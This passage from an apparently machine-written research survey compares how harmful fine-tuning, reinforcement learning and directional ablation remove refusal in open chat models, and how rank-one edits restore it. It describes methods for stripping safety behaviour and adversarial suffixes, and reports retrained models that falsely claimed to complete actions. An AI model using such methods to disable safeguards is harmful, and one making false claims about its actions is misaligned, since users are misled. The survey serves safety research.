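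The two methods also seem to act at different depths. Lee and colleagues found the shallowest layer at which restoring the original residual stream brought back at least half of the possible recovery. They compared it with the last layer at which the original model writes the refusal direction. That last writing layer came after the recovery layer in two models and before it in the other two. Where a model writes its refusal direction therefore did not predict where restoring its activations would repair the damage from fine-tuning.

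The recovery layer also moved from near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B to near the end when the first 18 of its 32 layers were frozen, but fine-tuning still removed refusal. As more of the model was frozen, the update's total length fell to as little as 55% of its unrestricted value, while its average length per unfrozen matrix rose by up to 57%. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore reach nearly the same refusal rate by changing quite different parts of the model.

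## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and ablation compared in the same models

By 2024, researchers were asking whether different ways of removing refusal leave a model in the same internal state. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng et al., 2024) compared two kinds of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One used explicit examples of compliance with harmful requests, while the other trained the model to adopt a new identity and start its answers by introducing itself. Both raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers, which GPT-4 scored on a five-point scale, from close to 1 to about 4.5.

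Explicit harmful training and identity training affected the model's internal representations differently. Leong and colleagues took the average difference between the original model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts and tested how well it still separated the two groups after fine-tuning. In the original model, the separation was strong from about the 14th layer onwards. After explicit harmful training, it was still strong in the middle layers but dropped sharply after about the 19th layer. After identity training, it stayed close to the original at every layer.

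Explicit training also moved the activations for harmful prompts much further than those for harmless ones, while identity training moved both by about the same distance. Leong and colleagues concluded that identity training shifts activations perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances alone don't establish this, because both groups could have moved by the same amount along that direction.

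Explicit training also lowered the model's scores for openings such as "Sorry" more than identity training did, by an average of 7.0 compared with 3.9. Both raised the scores for compliant openings by about 4. When the researchers forced answers to begin with up to 50 tokens of a refusal, both models still produced unsafe text about half as often as they did without it, and the identity-trained model did worse.

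These results come from one model and ten training examples per method, but they give a reason not to treat "harmful fine-tuning" as a single internal change.

### Three routes and how to compare them

Kabir and Tiganj compared three routes to lost refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and directional ablation.

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual harmful fine-tuning, in which the model trains on compliant answers that someone else has written. Reinforcement learning uses harmful requests without prewritten answers. The model writes several answers to each request, a second model scores them for harmfulness, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore builds on text the model can already produce, which might be why it disturbs the model less. Ablation works as described earlier, except that Kabir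 and Tiganj edited only selected writing matrices.

All three methods brought harmfulness, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, close to the maximum of 5. The researchers then used three kinds of measurement to look for internal differences.

The first compares how two models arrange the same prompts. Let X hold one model's activations at some layer, with one row per prompt and the average row subtracted, and let Y hold the other model's. The tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain the dot product of every pair of prompts. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how closely the two tables match:

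CKA = (sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

A score of 1 means the tables are identical up to scale. Kabir and Tiganj also used representational similarity analysis, which makes a similar comparison using the cosine distances between prompts.

Neither score changes if all the activations are rotated together. Suppose a harmful and a harmless prompt produce (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the original model, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the changed one. The CKA score is 1, but the first coordinate no longer separates the prompts. If later layers use that coordinate to decide whether to refuse, refusal could disappear without lowering the CKA score.

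The second measurement deals with this by looking only along the original model's refusal direction, r̂. It divides the separation in the changed model by the separation in the original:

retained separation = r̂ᵀ(mean harmful − mean harmless, changed model) / r̂ᵀ(mean harmful − mean harmless, original model)

The third is a repair. For each prompt, let a₀ be the component of the original model's activation along r̂, and a the same component in the changed model, whose full activation is h. The researchers replaced h with

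h′ = h + λ(a₀ − a)r̂

Setting λ = 1 restores the component along r̂ to its value in the original model and leaves everything perpendicular to r̂ as it is in the changed model. The reported result is the best across several layers and values of λ, with random directions as a control.

Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction as a fixed vector, which pushes every prompt towards refusal. In this repair, the size of the push depends on how the original model responded to each prompt. The repair therefore also gives the changed model the original model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, as far as that distinction lies along r̂.

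### What happened to the refusal direction

The pattern was broadly the same in both model families:

| Measurement | Ablation | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original model | Varies between models | Highest | Lowest |
| Separation along the refusal direction | Nearly gone | Much of it kept | Less than after reinforcement learning |
| Refusal after restoring that direction | Strong recovery | Partial recovery | Almost no recovery |

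The ablation result is mainly a check on the repair, because the repair puts back what ablation deleted. If the repair had failed in the ablated model, a failure in the other models would have meant little.

The partial recovery after reinforcement learning is more informative. Suppose the original component on a harmful prompt is 10, and it falls to 0 after ablation but only to 7 after reinforcement learning. With λ = 1, the repair adds 10 in the first case and 3 in the second. If most of the component remains after reinforcement learning and the model still complies, the missing part is unlikely to be the only reason it complies. Reinforcement learning probably also changed how later layers respond to the direction, or strengthened a competing signal that favours compliance.

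Kabir and Tiganj describe reinforcement learning as leaving the refusal geometry largely intact while changing how it drives behaviour. This reading is reasonable, but their measurements don't show where the change occurs. After reinforcement learning, the models stayed close to the originals in the earlier layers and diverged mainly in later ones, which is consistent with a change in how they use the refusal direction. The ablated Qwen model followed a similar pattern but diverged further in the deeper layers, while the ablated Llama model began to diverge at a much earlier layer.

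Fine-tuning is the clearest case of a different mechanism. The fine-tuned models kept complying even when the researchers restored the original component on each prompt, so its loss can't have been the only thing keeping them from refusing. The researchers chose the best of several layers and strengths, which should have helped the restoration work, so its failure is stronger evidence than a failure at a single setting would be.

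They also tested whether reinforcement learning leads to different states when the training requests differ. Models trained on harmful requests from a single category gave harmful answers across 16 categories, with an average score of about 4.6, except for the model trained on privacy violations. The others resembled one another more than they resembled the original model. Some of that resemblance could come from reinforcement learning in general, since the comparison didn't include a model trained the same way on harmless requests. But the resemblance contrasts with the two kinds of fine-tuning that Leong and colleagues compared, where different data led to different internal changes.

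After reinforcement learning, the models also accepted harmless requests they couldn't fulfil. They claimed to have completed actions that were unavailable to them and made up information about things that don't exist. Further targeted training greatly reduced these false claims without restoring refusal of harmful requests. The reinforcement learning seems to have taught a broad habit of accepting requests, parts of which can change independently.

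### Judging harm without refusing

A model can comply with a harmful request and still classify it as harmful. To test for this, Kabir and Tiganj showed each model a harmful request and told it not to answer but to rate how far the request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. They took each rating from the probabilities of the answer labels, so a badly formatted reply couldn't affect the score.

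Both models' ratings stayed close to their original levels after reinforcement learning but collapsed after fine-tuning. After ablation, Llama's ratings stayed near the top of the scale, while Qwen's fell to an intermediate level.

The researchers also tested whether a reminder could bring back safe behaviour. They asked the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it, and scored the harmfulness of the answers as before.

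| Model and route | Direct request | With safety reminder | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Kabir and Tiganj call the reminder's effect on the fine-tuned models "negligible". One could argue that for Qwen but not for Llama, where the fine-tuned model's score fell slightly more than that of the model trained with reinforcement learning and ended slightly lower. The Llama results don't support the claim that a reminder works much better after reinforcement learning.

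In an earlier version of the paper, the fine-tuned Llama's score fell only from 4.83 to 4.78, which is negligible, so the wording may have been written for those numbers and never updated. The same experiment on the same model has therefore produced almost no effect in one version and a large effect in the other. The Qwen results changed less between versions. In the earlier one, the score fell from 4.99 to 1.53 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and from 4.54 to 4.29 for the fine-tuned model.

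A lower harmfulness score can also come from a confused or useless answer rather than a refusal, which matters especially for the fine-tuned Llama.

### How much of the difference is general damage

Fine-tuning seriously harmed Llama's ordinary abilities. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 76.9% to 2.4%. The table below gives the average score on five other tests, which cover common sense and science knowledge. Guessing would average about 35% on them.

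| Model | Original | Ablation | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 59.3% | 63.1% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 69.2% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

The fine-tuned Llama lost more than half its margin over guessing. A model in that state might drift from the original, rate harmful requests badly and fail to respond to a repair, regardless of what had happened to its refusal mechanism. If the later layers no longer work properly, restoring one component of their input may not help. The random-direction control can't explain a failed repair, because it only tests whether a successful one is specific to r̂.

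Qwen is therefore the better test. After fine-tuning, its GSM8K score fell from 83.8% to 74.6%, and it lost only about a seventh of its margin over guessing on the other five benchmarks, so general damage is a much weaker explanation for its other results. Its harm ratings still collapsed, the reminder had little effect, and restoring the refusal direction didn't repair it.

Fine-tuning used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, 100 times higher than reinforcement learning did, so some of the contrast between them may come from how far each run moved the weights. The fine-tuned models also lost ordinary ability as they became more harmful over the course of training, while the models trained by reinforcement learning kept most of theirs. A fairer comparison would use versions of the models with equal losses of ability, or with weight updates of equal length. The researchers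 didn't repeat their runs with different random seeds, so the size of the differences between methods is uncertain.

Both training runs could change every weight, and neither restricted the rank of its update. The paper doesn't report the rank or singular values of either update, but unrestricted training has usually produced high-rank updates in other models, so these were probably high-rank too.

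Kabir and Tiganj compared a rank-one edit to each matrix with two updates of unlimited rank, so the difference in rank could explain some of the difference in outcome. The rank-16 adapters that Lee and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B fall between these. Restoring the refusal direction in that model recovered more refusal than Kabir and Tiganj found, though the method was different and the recovery was still far from complete. Restoring the full residual stream did bring refusals back, so the later layers could still produce them. Limiting the rank of harmful fine-tuning doesn't seem to make it act like ablation.

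### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

A model that rates a request as harmful and then answers it must store its judgement of harm at least partly separately from its decision to answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this separation in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

The study compared the last token of the user's request with the last of the template tokens that follow it and mark where the model's answer begins. Both positions can carry information about the whole request, because no part of it comes later. Removing the template tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2, so what happens at those tokens evidently contributes to refusal.

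Zhao and colleagues tested what each position represents using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, activations for the accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the template they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Activations for the refused harmless requests were likewise closer to those for other harmless requests at the first position and to those for other refused requests at the second. The first position therefore mostly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the second mostly reflects whether the model will refuse it.

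Subtracting the averages at each position gives a separate direction. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine of about 0.1. That is roughly eight times the typical magnitude of the cosine between random directions in a residual stream as wide as Llama 2's, but only about 1% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other.

Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests can cause refusal. In Llama 3, the highest refusal rate was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. Another test was therefore needed to distinguish the effects of the two directions.

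Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No", so that recognising harm called for an agreeable word. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

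The two interventions weren't quite equivalent, because the researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question but the refusal direction to the whole prompt. They had to do this because the refusal direction had almost no effect otherwise. The refusal direction may also make the model more likely to say "No" whatever the question is. That would still support their view that this direction carries a fairly superficial signal to decline rather than a judgement about harm.

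Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents harm or refusal. They measured it near the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues find that the model mostly represents refusal. Deleting the direction could therefore leave the model's recognition of harm largely intact, as Kabir and Tiganj's results with an ablated Llama suggest.

Refusal directions were also more alike across types of harm than harmfulness directions were. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for requests about hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those for other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness directions. A change that acts on refusal would therefore carry over easily from one category to another, as it did in the models that Kabir and Tiganj trained on a single category.

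### Whether the direction survives fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. They scored its internal judgement of harm by averaging, over all layers, the difference

cos(h, average harmful activation) − cos(h, average harmless activation)

where h is the activation at the end of the request. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but the score stayed almost the same however many examples they used.

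This may not contradict the collapse in harm ratings that Kabir and Tiganj found after fine-tuning, because the two tests measure different things. A fine-tuned model could still separate harmful from harmless requests internally without being able to express the difference when asked. Similarly, Leong and colleagues found that harmful prompts remained easy to pick out in the middle layers even where the separation failed in higher layers.

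The training probably also disturbed the model less than training on someone else's text would have, because the compliant answers came from the model itself, after the researchers had suppressed its refusal by steering. Answers in a model's own style leave it less to learn. The measure of harmfulness also has limits. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, a detector based on it recognised only 20% to 53% of the examples in each category of a different collection of harmful text, until the researchers added examples from that collection.

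They also recalculated the refusal direction after fine-tuning, using harmless requests and harmful requests that the model now accepted. Adding this new direction to harmless requests still caused high rates of refusal, which fell only slightly with more training examples.

This seems puzzling because the direction is the average difference between the two groups. Adding it at the end of a harmless prompt should move the activation roughly to where harmful prompts already are, and the fine-tuned model complies with those. The steering was probably much stronger than the signal a harmful request produces by itself. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues added the vector at every token of the request. If they did the same here, the later layers could still turn a large enough signal into a refusal, even though the ordinary signal was no longer sufficient.

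On that reading, fine-tuning had raised the threshold for refusal without destroying the mechanism. Kabir and Tiganj's repair was a weaker test of this, because it brought the component back towards its original level instead of adding a large extra signal everywhere. The two findings are compatible, but the difference in how heavily the researchers trained their models could also explain them.

### Whether the direction still controls refusal

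A model's refusal direction can remain after fine-tuning but no longer affect whether the model refuses. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested for this by removing each fine-tuned model's own refusal direction. They used rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices to fine-tune Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. The training weakened refusal in every task order they tried, even though none of the tasks involved harmful requests.

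They also tested ways of preventing this. One mixed in examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Another trained the model to match the original's output scores on the same examples, a method called distillation. After training, they recalculated the refusal direction and measured the share of refusals that disappeared when they removed it:

share removed = 1 − (refusal rate after removal / refusal rate before removal)

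| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Refusal rate | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 1.00 | 97% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B, tasks only | 0.89 | 64% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, with refusal examples | 0.83 | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B, with distillation | 1.00 | 98% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 1.00 | 72% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B, tasks only | 0.74 | 15% | −29% |
| Mistral-7B, with refusal examples | 0.72 | 99% | 19% |
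| Mistral-7B, with distillation | 0.98 | 70% | 32% |

(Averages over three task orders, measured on 60 harmful requests.)

In Llama, training on the tasks alone removed about a third of refusals, but the remaining refusals depended on the refusal direction almost as much as before. This training seems to have weakened the original mechanism without replacing it.

Adding refusal examples had the opposite effect. The model refused every harmful request, and removing its refusal direction made hardly any difference. The direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the original, so this measure alone would suggest that it worked much as before. The contrast with distillation held across three random seeds for one task order.

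The negative share in Mistral means that removing the direction slightly increased refusal. A refusal rate of 15% is about nine of the 60 requests, so a rise of 29% adds only two or three more.

The low figure for Llama after training on refusal examples doesn't rule out that some other single direction controls refusal. Removing the direction from the original Llama-3-8B eliminated only 69% of refusals in this experiment, whereas Arditi and colleagues eliminated nearly all of them in the same model, using different prompts and judges. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also calculated the direction at a fixed layer and position, which may not have been the best place after training.

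The choice of harmless prompts could also have weakened the estimate. These prompts were harmless questions that sound dangerous, taken from the XSTest test set. After training on refusal examples, Llama refused 25% of such questions, up from 5%. When a model refuses some prompts in both the harmful and harmless groups, part of the refusal signal cancels in the subtraction.

Similarity to the original direction was a poor guide to behaviour. Distillation in Mistral left the direction almost unchanged (cosine 0.98), and the model gave harmful answers to 47% of HarmBench requests. Refusal examples turned the direction much further (0.72) and cut harmful answers to 1%. Training on the tasks alone turned it almost as far (0.74), but the model gave harmful answers to 70% of requests.

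## Retraining a model whose refusal direction was removed

The comparisons so far all start from a chat model that still refuses. Glass and colleagues started from ablated models instead and trained them further, mostly on harmless data. If training restores refusal by undoing ablation, the weights should regain the component that ablation deleted. Refusal returned in half of their runs, but the weights regained almost none of that component.

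### Ablating first and fine-tuning afterwards

The five models were three Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, SOLAR-10.7B and Qwen3-14B. Glass and colleagues ablated the Llama models completely and the other two partially. They then retrained every weight, because they considered this the hardest test of whether the edit would survive.

Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the answers in OpenOrca are refusals, which would be roughly 260 of the examples used. Reinforcement learning used prompts from conversations released by Anthropic. A small share of these prompts were harmful, and the model received a low score for complying with those.

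| Model | Original | After ablation | Then supervised fine-tuning | Or reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

(Refusal rates on 100 harmful requests, as judged by a language model.)

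Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of ablation's effect on average, and reinforcement learning undid 2%. Because each model was tested on only 100 requests, the rates after supervised fine-tuning could be off by up to about ten percentage points either way, which is small compared with the recovery.

The same supervised training raised average refusal in the unablated models only from 90% to 94%, but it raised unablated SOLAR's rate from 60% to 79%. The ablated SOLAR's 62% after training is therefore not a full recovery, even though it slightly exceeds the model's original rate.

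The two kinds of training used different data and settings, and Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the contrast to the training method. One likely reason for the contrast is that the ablated models rarely wrote refusals, so reinforcement learning had few to reward. Reinforcement learning also used a learning rate ten times lower.

Ablation lost the most effect in Qwen and SOLAR, the two models where it was partial. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen kept 15% of the reduction in refusal and SOLAR kept none, while the Llama models kept 38% to 56%. A partial edit may be easier to overcome because some of the original component remains, but the models also differ in family and size.

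### Measuring how much of the edit training reversed

Glass and colleagues measured the attention output and feed-forward down matrices. Ablation deletes the row r̂ᵀW from each of them, and their *vector recovery ratio* compares the length of this row at three stages:

recovery ratio = (‖r̂ᵀW_retrained‖ − ‖r̂ᵀW_ablated‖) / (‖r̂ᵀW_original‖ − ‖r̂ᵀW_ablated‖)

The ratio is 0 if training leaves the row as short as ablation made it, and 1 if the row regains its original length. But a row of the right length can still point the wrong way. The *reversal fraction* accounts for this by comparing the whole training update, U, with the whole ablation edit, E:

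U = W_retrained − W_ablated

E = W_ablated − W_original

reversal fraction = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of U and E. The fraction is 1 if U exactly cancels E, and 0 if U has no component along E, however large U is.

In the earlier two-by-two example, ablation deletes the row (3, 2). Suppose training then writes the row (0.03, 0.02) along r̂. This is a hundredth of the deleted row, so the recovery ratio and the reversal fraction are both 1%. If training writes (−0.02, 0.03) instead, the new row has the same length but is perpendicular to the deleted one, so the recovery ratio is still 1% but the reversal fraction is zero.

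For a fully ablated matrix, the two measures are related by

reversal fraction = recovery ratio × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the new row and the deleted one. The average cosine was 0.071 in the six runs on fully ablated Llama models. Random rows of this size would typically have a cosine below 0.02 in magnitude, so the new rows leaned slightly towards the deleted ones but were nearly perpendicular to them. Glass and colleagues say that about 93% of the new component points away from the deleted row, apparently by subtracting the cosine from one. In terms of squared length, the figure is more than 99%, because the share along the deleted row is roughly 0.071², or 0.5%.

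They also ran the experiment with a second edit, which strengthened a direction for brief answers. That gave 20 runs in total, and their headline figures cover all of them:

| Edit and later training | Recovery ratio | Reversal fraction | Update along the edited direction, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation, supervised | 1.02% | 0.27% | 2.5 times |
| Refusal ablation, reinforcement | 0.53% | 0.04% | 4.1 times |
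| Brevity, supervised | 0.04% | 0.04% | 1.7 times |
| Brevity, reinforcement | 0.01% | 0.01% | 3.5 times |

The reversal fraction averaged 0.09% over the 20 runs. The maximum, 0.79%, came from SOLAR after ablation and supervised fine-tuning, which was also the run where the original behaviour recovered most. Across all the runs, however, the recovery ratio did not correlate significantly with how far behaviour recovered (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

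These fractions are small partly because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. The recovery ratio stayed below 2% in every run, so in a fully ablated model the reversal fraction would have stayed below 2% even if the new rows had pointed exactly along the deleted ones. The cosine is better evidence that training did something other than undo the edit, because it doesn't depend on the size of the update.

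The last column shows that training did change what the matrices write along r̂. To calculate its values, Glass and colleagues divided the update's size along r̂ by the original weights' size along r̂, then compared the result with the average for 1,000 random directions. On average, the result for r̂ was 2.9 times the random level. But the ratio was higher after reinforcement learning, which barely restored refusal, than after supervised fine-tuning, which restored much of it, so extra writing along r̂ is not a reliable sign that refusal has returned.

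Lee and colleagues found a similar excess along r̂ after harmful fine-tuning. Here the excess appears after training on mostly harmless data that brought refusal back, so an excess of this size doesn't seem to be specific to removing refusal. The numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because Glass and colleagues scaled their measure by the original weights.

### How refusal could have returned

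Glass and colleagues conclude that refusal must have returned through other pathways. Their measurements rule out a simple reversal of the edit in the matrices they examined, but several explanations remain possible.

One possibility is that the matrices write along r̂ again, but in response to different inputs. The deleted row responded to one input pattern, and a new row could respond to another that is also common in harmful requests. Even a row with a small norm could produce a useful signal if those inputs matched it closely. Later layers would then receive a refusal signal along the old direction, even though the reversal fraction stayed near zero.

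Alternatively, the matrices may write refusal along other directions. Training may also have changed how later layers read the residual stream, through matrices that Glass and colleagues did not measure.

Removing the refusal direction again after retraining would help to separate these explanations. Refusal should disappear again if the model had gone back to writing along r̂, but mostly survive if it had come to depend on other directions. Glass and colleagues expect it to survive, but they did not run this test. They also did not trace whether training built a new mechanism or redirected signals through an existing one. Redirecting signals would help to explain how so few refusal examples had such a large effect, especially if the ablated models could still recognise harmful requests.

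Deliberate training can produce refusal that doesn't depend on the original direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse while deleting the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. This cut attack success by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack, including attacks on the refusal direction itself.

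In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeated a similar process ten times. In each round, they found a direction that controlled refusal and trained the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones deleted. Afterwards, deleting all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%.

A variant of this experiment shows why the result may not apply to ordinary retraining. When each round deleted only the newest direction, the model could keep using the earlier ones. Deleting all ten afterwards raised harmful answers to 97%. Training evidently produces a separate mechanism for refusal more reliably when the earlier directions stay deleted. In the experiment by Glass and colleagues, the matrices could write along r̂ again once training began.

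### Strengthening refusal with a rank-one edit

If later layers still respond to the refusal direction after fine-tuning, writing more along it should strengthen refusal without further training. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, introduced an edit of this kind, called Rank-One Safety Injection. It changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream by

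ΔW = α r̂ w̄ᵀ

where α sets the strength and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. The update has rank one and writes along r̂, as ablation does, but its row is different. In the two-by-two example, it is (2, 1.5) instead of (3, 2).

The dot product of this row with an input is the average of the entries in the matrix's output, so nothing in the row is specific to harmful requests. The input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 4), so with α = 1 the edit adds 3.5 units along r̂. The input (2, −3) gives (−4, 3), so the edit subtracts half a unit. Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that the edit pushes an average input towards refusal. This may be enough to make the model refuse harmful requests it was already close to refusing, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

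The test covered nine aligned chat models and 550 harmful instructions, with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B and from 79.5% to 92.7% in Llama-3.2-1B. The other seven models already scored above 90%, so they had less room to improve. Compliance with harmless instructions fell most in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, by 7.2 percentage points.

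Abu Shairah and colleagues ran a harder test on four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety restrictions. These models refuse too rarely to give a clear refusal direction, so the researchers estimated the direction with an instruction to reject harmful requests in place, then removed the instruction to test the edited models.

| Dolphin model | Before the edit | Direction found with the safety instruction | Direction found without it |
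|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 100.0% | 88.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

(Share of harmful instructions refused, according to Llama Guard 3.)

Compliance with harmless instructions stayed above 99% in all four models, so the edit did not make them refuse everything. The models could still refuse when something produced the right signal, but in three of the four, harmful requests alone did not yield a usable direction. The direction came from the Dolphin models, so this experiment can't show that an earlier chat model used the same one.

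Two differences may explain why this edit led to an improvement while restoring the refusal direction in the activations of harmfully fine-tuned models gave weak results. Those repairs used the original model's direction, while this edit uses a direction estimated in the changed model under an instruction that makes it refuse. The models were also altered by different training.

### Whether the direction survives ordinary fine-tuning

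Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested the original direction more directly. They worked with public versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2 9B that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, takes r̂ from the chat model before this fine-tuning and adds

ΔW = α r̂(r̂ᵀΠW)

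to the fine-tuned model. As in the method of Wei and colleagues, Π keeps only the main directions in which a matrix produces output on harmful prompts. The paper lists ranks from 1,048 to 3,096, but these count the directions in Π. The update itself is one column times one row, so its rank is one. It also changes at most two matrices, in a single layer.

The row r̂ᵀΠW amplifies what the matrix already writes along r̂ within the chosen output directions. SPECTRA would therefore not change a fully ablated matrix, whose outputs are all perpendicular to r̂. The directions in Π are then also perpendicular to r̂, so the new row is zero. Rank-One Safety Injection can still write along r̂, because its row doesn't depend on r̂.

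| Fine-tuned model | Plain harmful requests | With an adversarial suffix | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 29% → 12% |
| Llama-2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17% → 7% |
| Llama-2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8% → 7% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20% → 5% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 72% → 7% |

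(Share of requests that succeeded before and after SPECTRA. An adversarial suffix is a string of text optimised to defeat refusal.)

Four of the five models already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so most of the improvement was in resisting attacks and refusing specialised requests. Only the Gemma finance model had become substantially less likely to refuse plain harmful requests, and SPECTRA restored those refusals.

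With SPECTRA, the share of harmless instructions refused changed by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points. When Chhabra and colleagues applied Rank-One Safety Injection to the same models, the share rose by 5.7 to 9.5 points. This fits the difference between the two rows, since SPECTRA's row is tied to output on harmful prompts. However, Chhabra and colleagues tuned SPECTRA's strength for each model, so the comparison may favour their own method.

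In the medical Llama-2, they also compared the original direction with one recalculated after fine-tuning, applying each to whole matrices at the same layer, without Π. Attacks with an adversarial suffix succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 4% after an edit with the original direction, and 25% after an edit with the recalculated one. The original direction was therefore still useful after fine-tuning, and more effective than the recalculated one.

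The medical model wrote about a quarter less along either direction than the original chat model. Almost all of this reduction came from changes that earlier layers made to the examined layer's inputs, rather than from changes to that layer's own weights. Unlike ablation, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have weakened the signal that triggers refusal in this model while leaving most of the writing along r̂ in place.

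Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, give broader evidence that one direction can work across many fine-tuned versions of a model. They took a safety direction from a chat model and added it to other versions of the same model as a rank-one edit. Eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B scored on average 4.9 points below the chat model on safety, and the edit raised their average by about 8.5 points. Since the gain exceeded the loss, part of the edit's effect was extra caution rather than a return to the original behaviour. Four versions of Qwen3-1.7B had lost no safety on average, and making them safer involved a sharper trade-off with unnecessary refusals and general ability.

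Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found that the refusal direction also changes during ordinary training. They recalculated it at intervals while training Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models on reasoning problems and general conversation. It turned steadily away from its original orientation, most sharply early in training, and drifted strongly in the deeper layers of all three models. A penalty on activation shifts along the original direction reduced both the drift and the loss of safety. Strong penalties also reduced how much the models learned from the new task, so some of the protection may have come from limiting training in general.

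Edits that use the old direction can succeed despite the drift because their effect depends on how later layers respond to the added vector. The recalculated direction is estimated from the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Fine-tuning can change those activations enough to rotate the estimate while later layers still respond to the original direction.

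## Why refusal training leaves a low-dimensional target

Directional ablation works because requests about bombs, fraud and harassment all push a chat model's activations along roughly the same direction. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) proposes that this happens because the refusals in the training data tend to begin with the same word, so they push the model the same way.

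### One training step on one matrix

Suppose a matrix W receives the input xᵢ at token i. Training computes an error signal gᵢ for the matrix's output, which is the direction in which a small change to that output would increase the loss fastest. One step of plain gradient descent then changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η(g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + g₃x₃ᵀ + …)

where η is the learning rate. Each token contributes one column times one row. As *Backward Lens* (2024) proves, the rank of the sum therefore can't exceed the number of tokens.

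It can be much lower. If every error signal is a multiple of one vector g, so that gᵢ = cᵢg, then

ΔW = −ηg(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + …)ᵀ

This has rank one, however many tokens there are. For example, if g = (0.6, 0.8), the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the strengths are 3 and 2, and η = 1, then the step is −[[1.8, 1.2], [2.4, 1.6]], which is the ablation update from the earlier two-by-two example. Gradient descent could in principle make that edit in one step if every error signal pointed along r̂.

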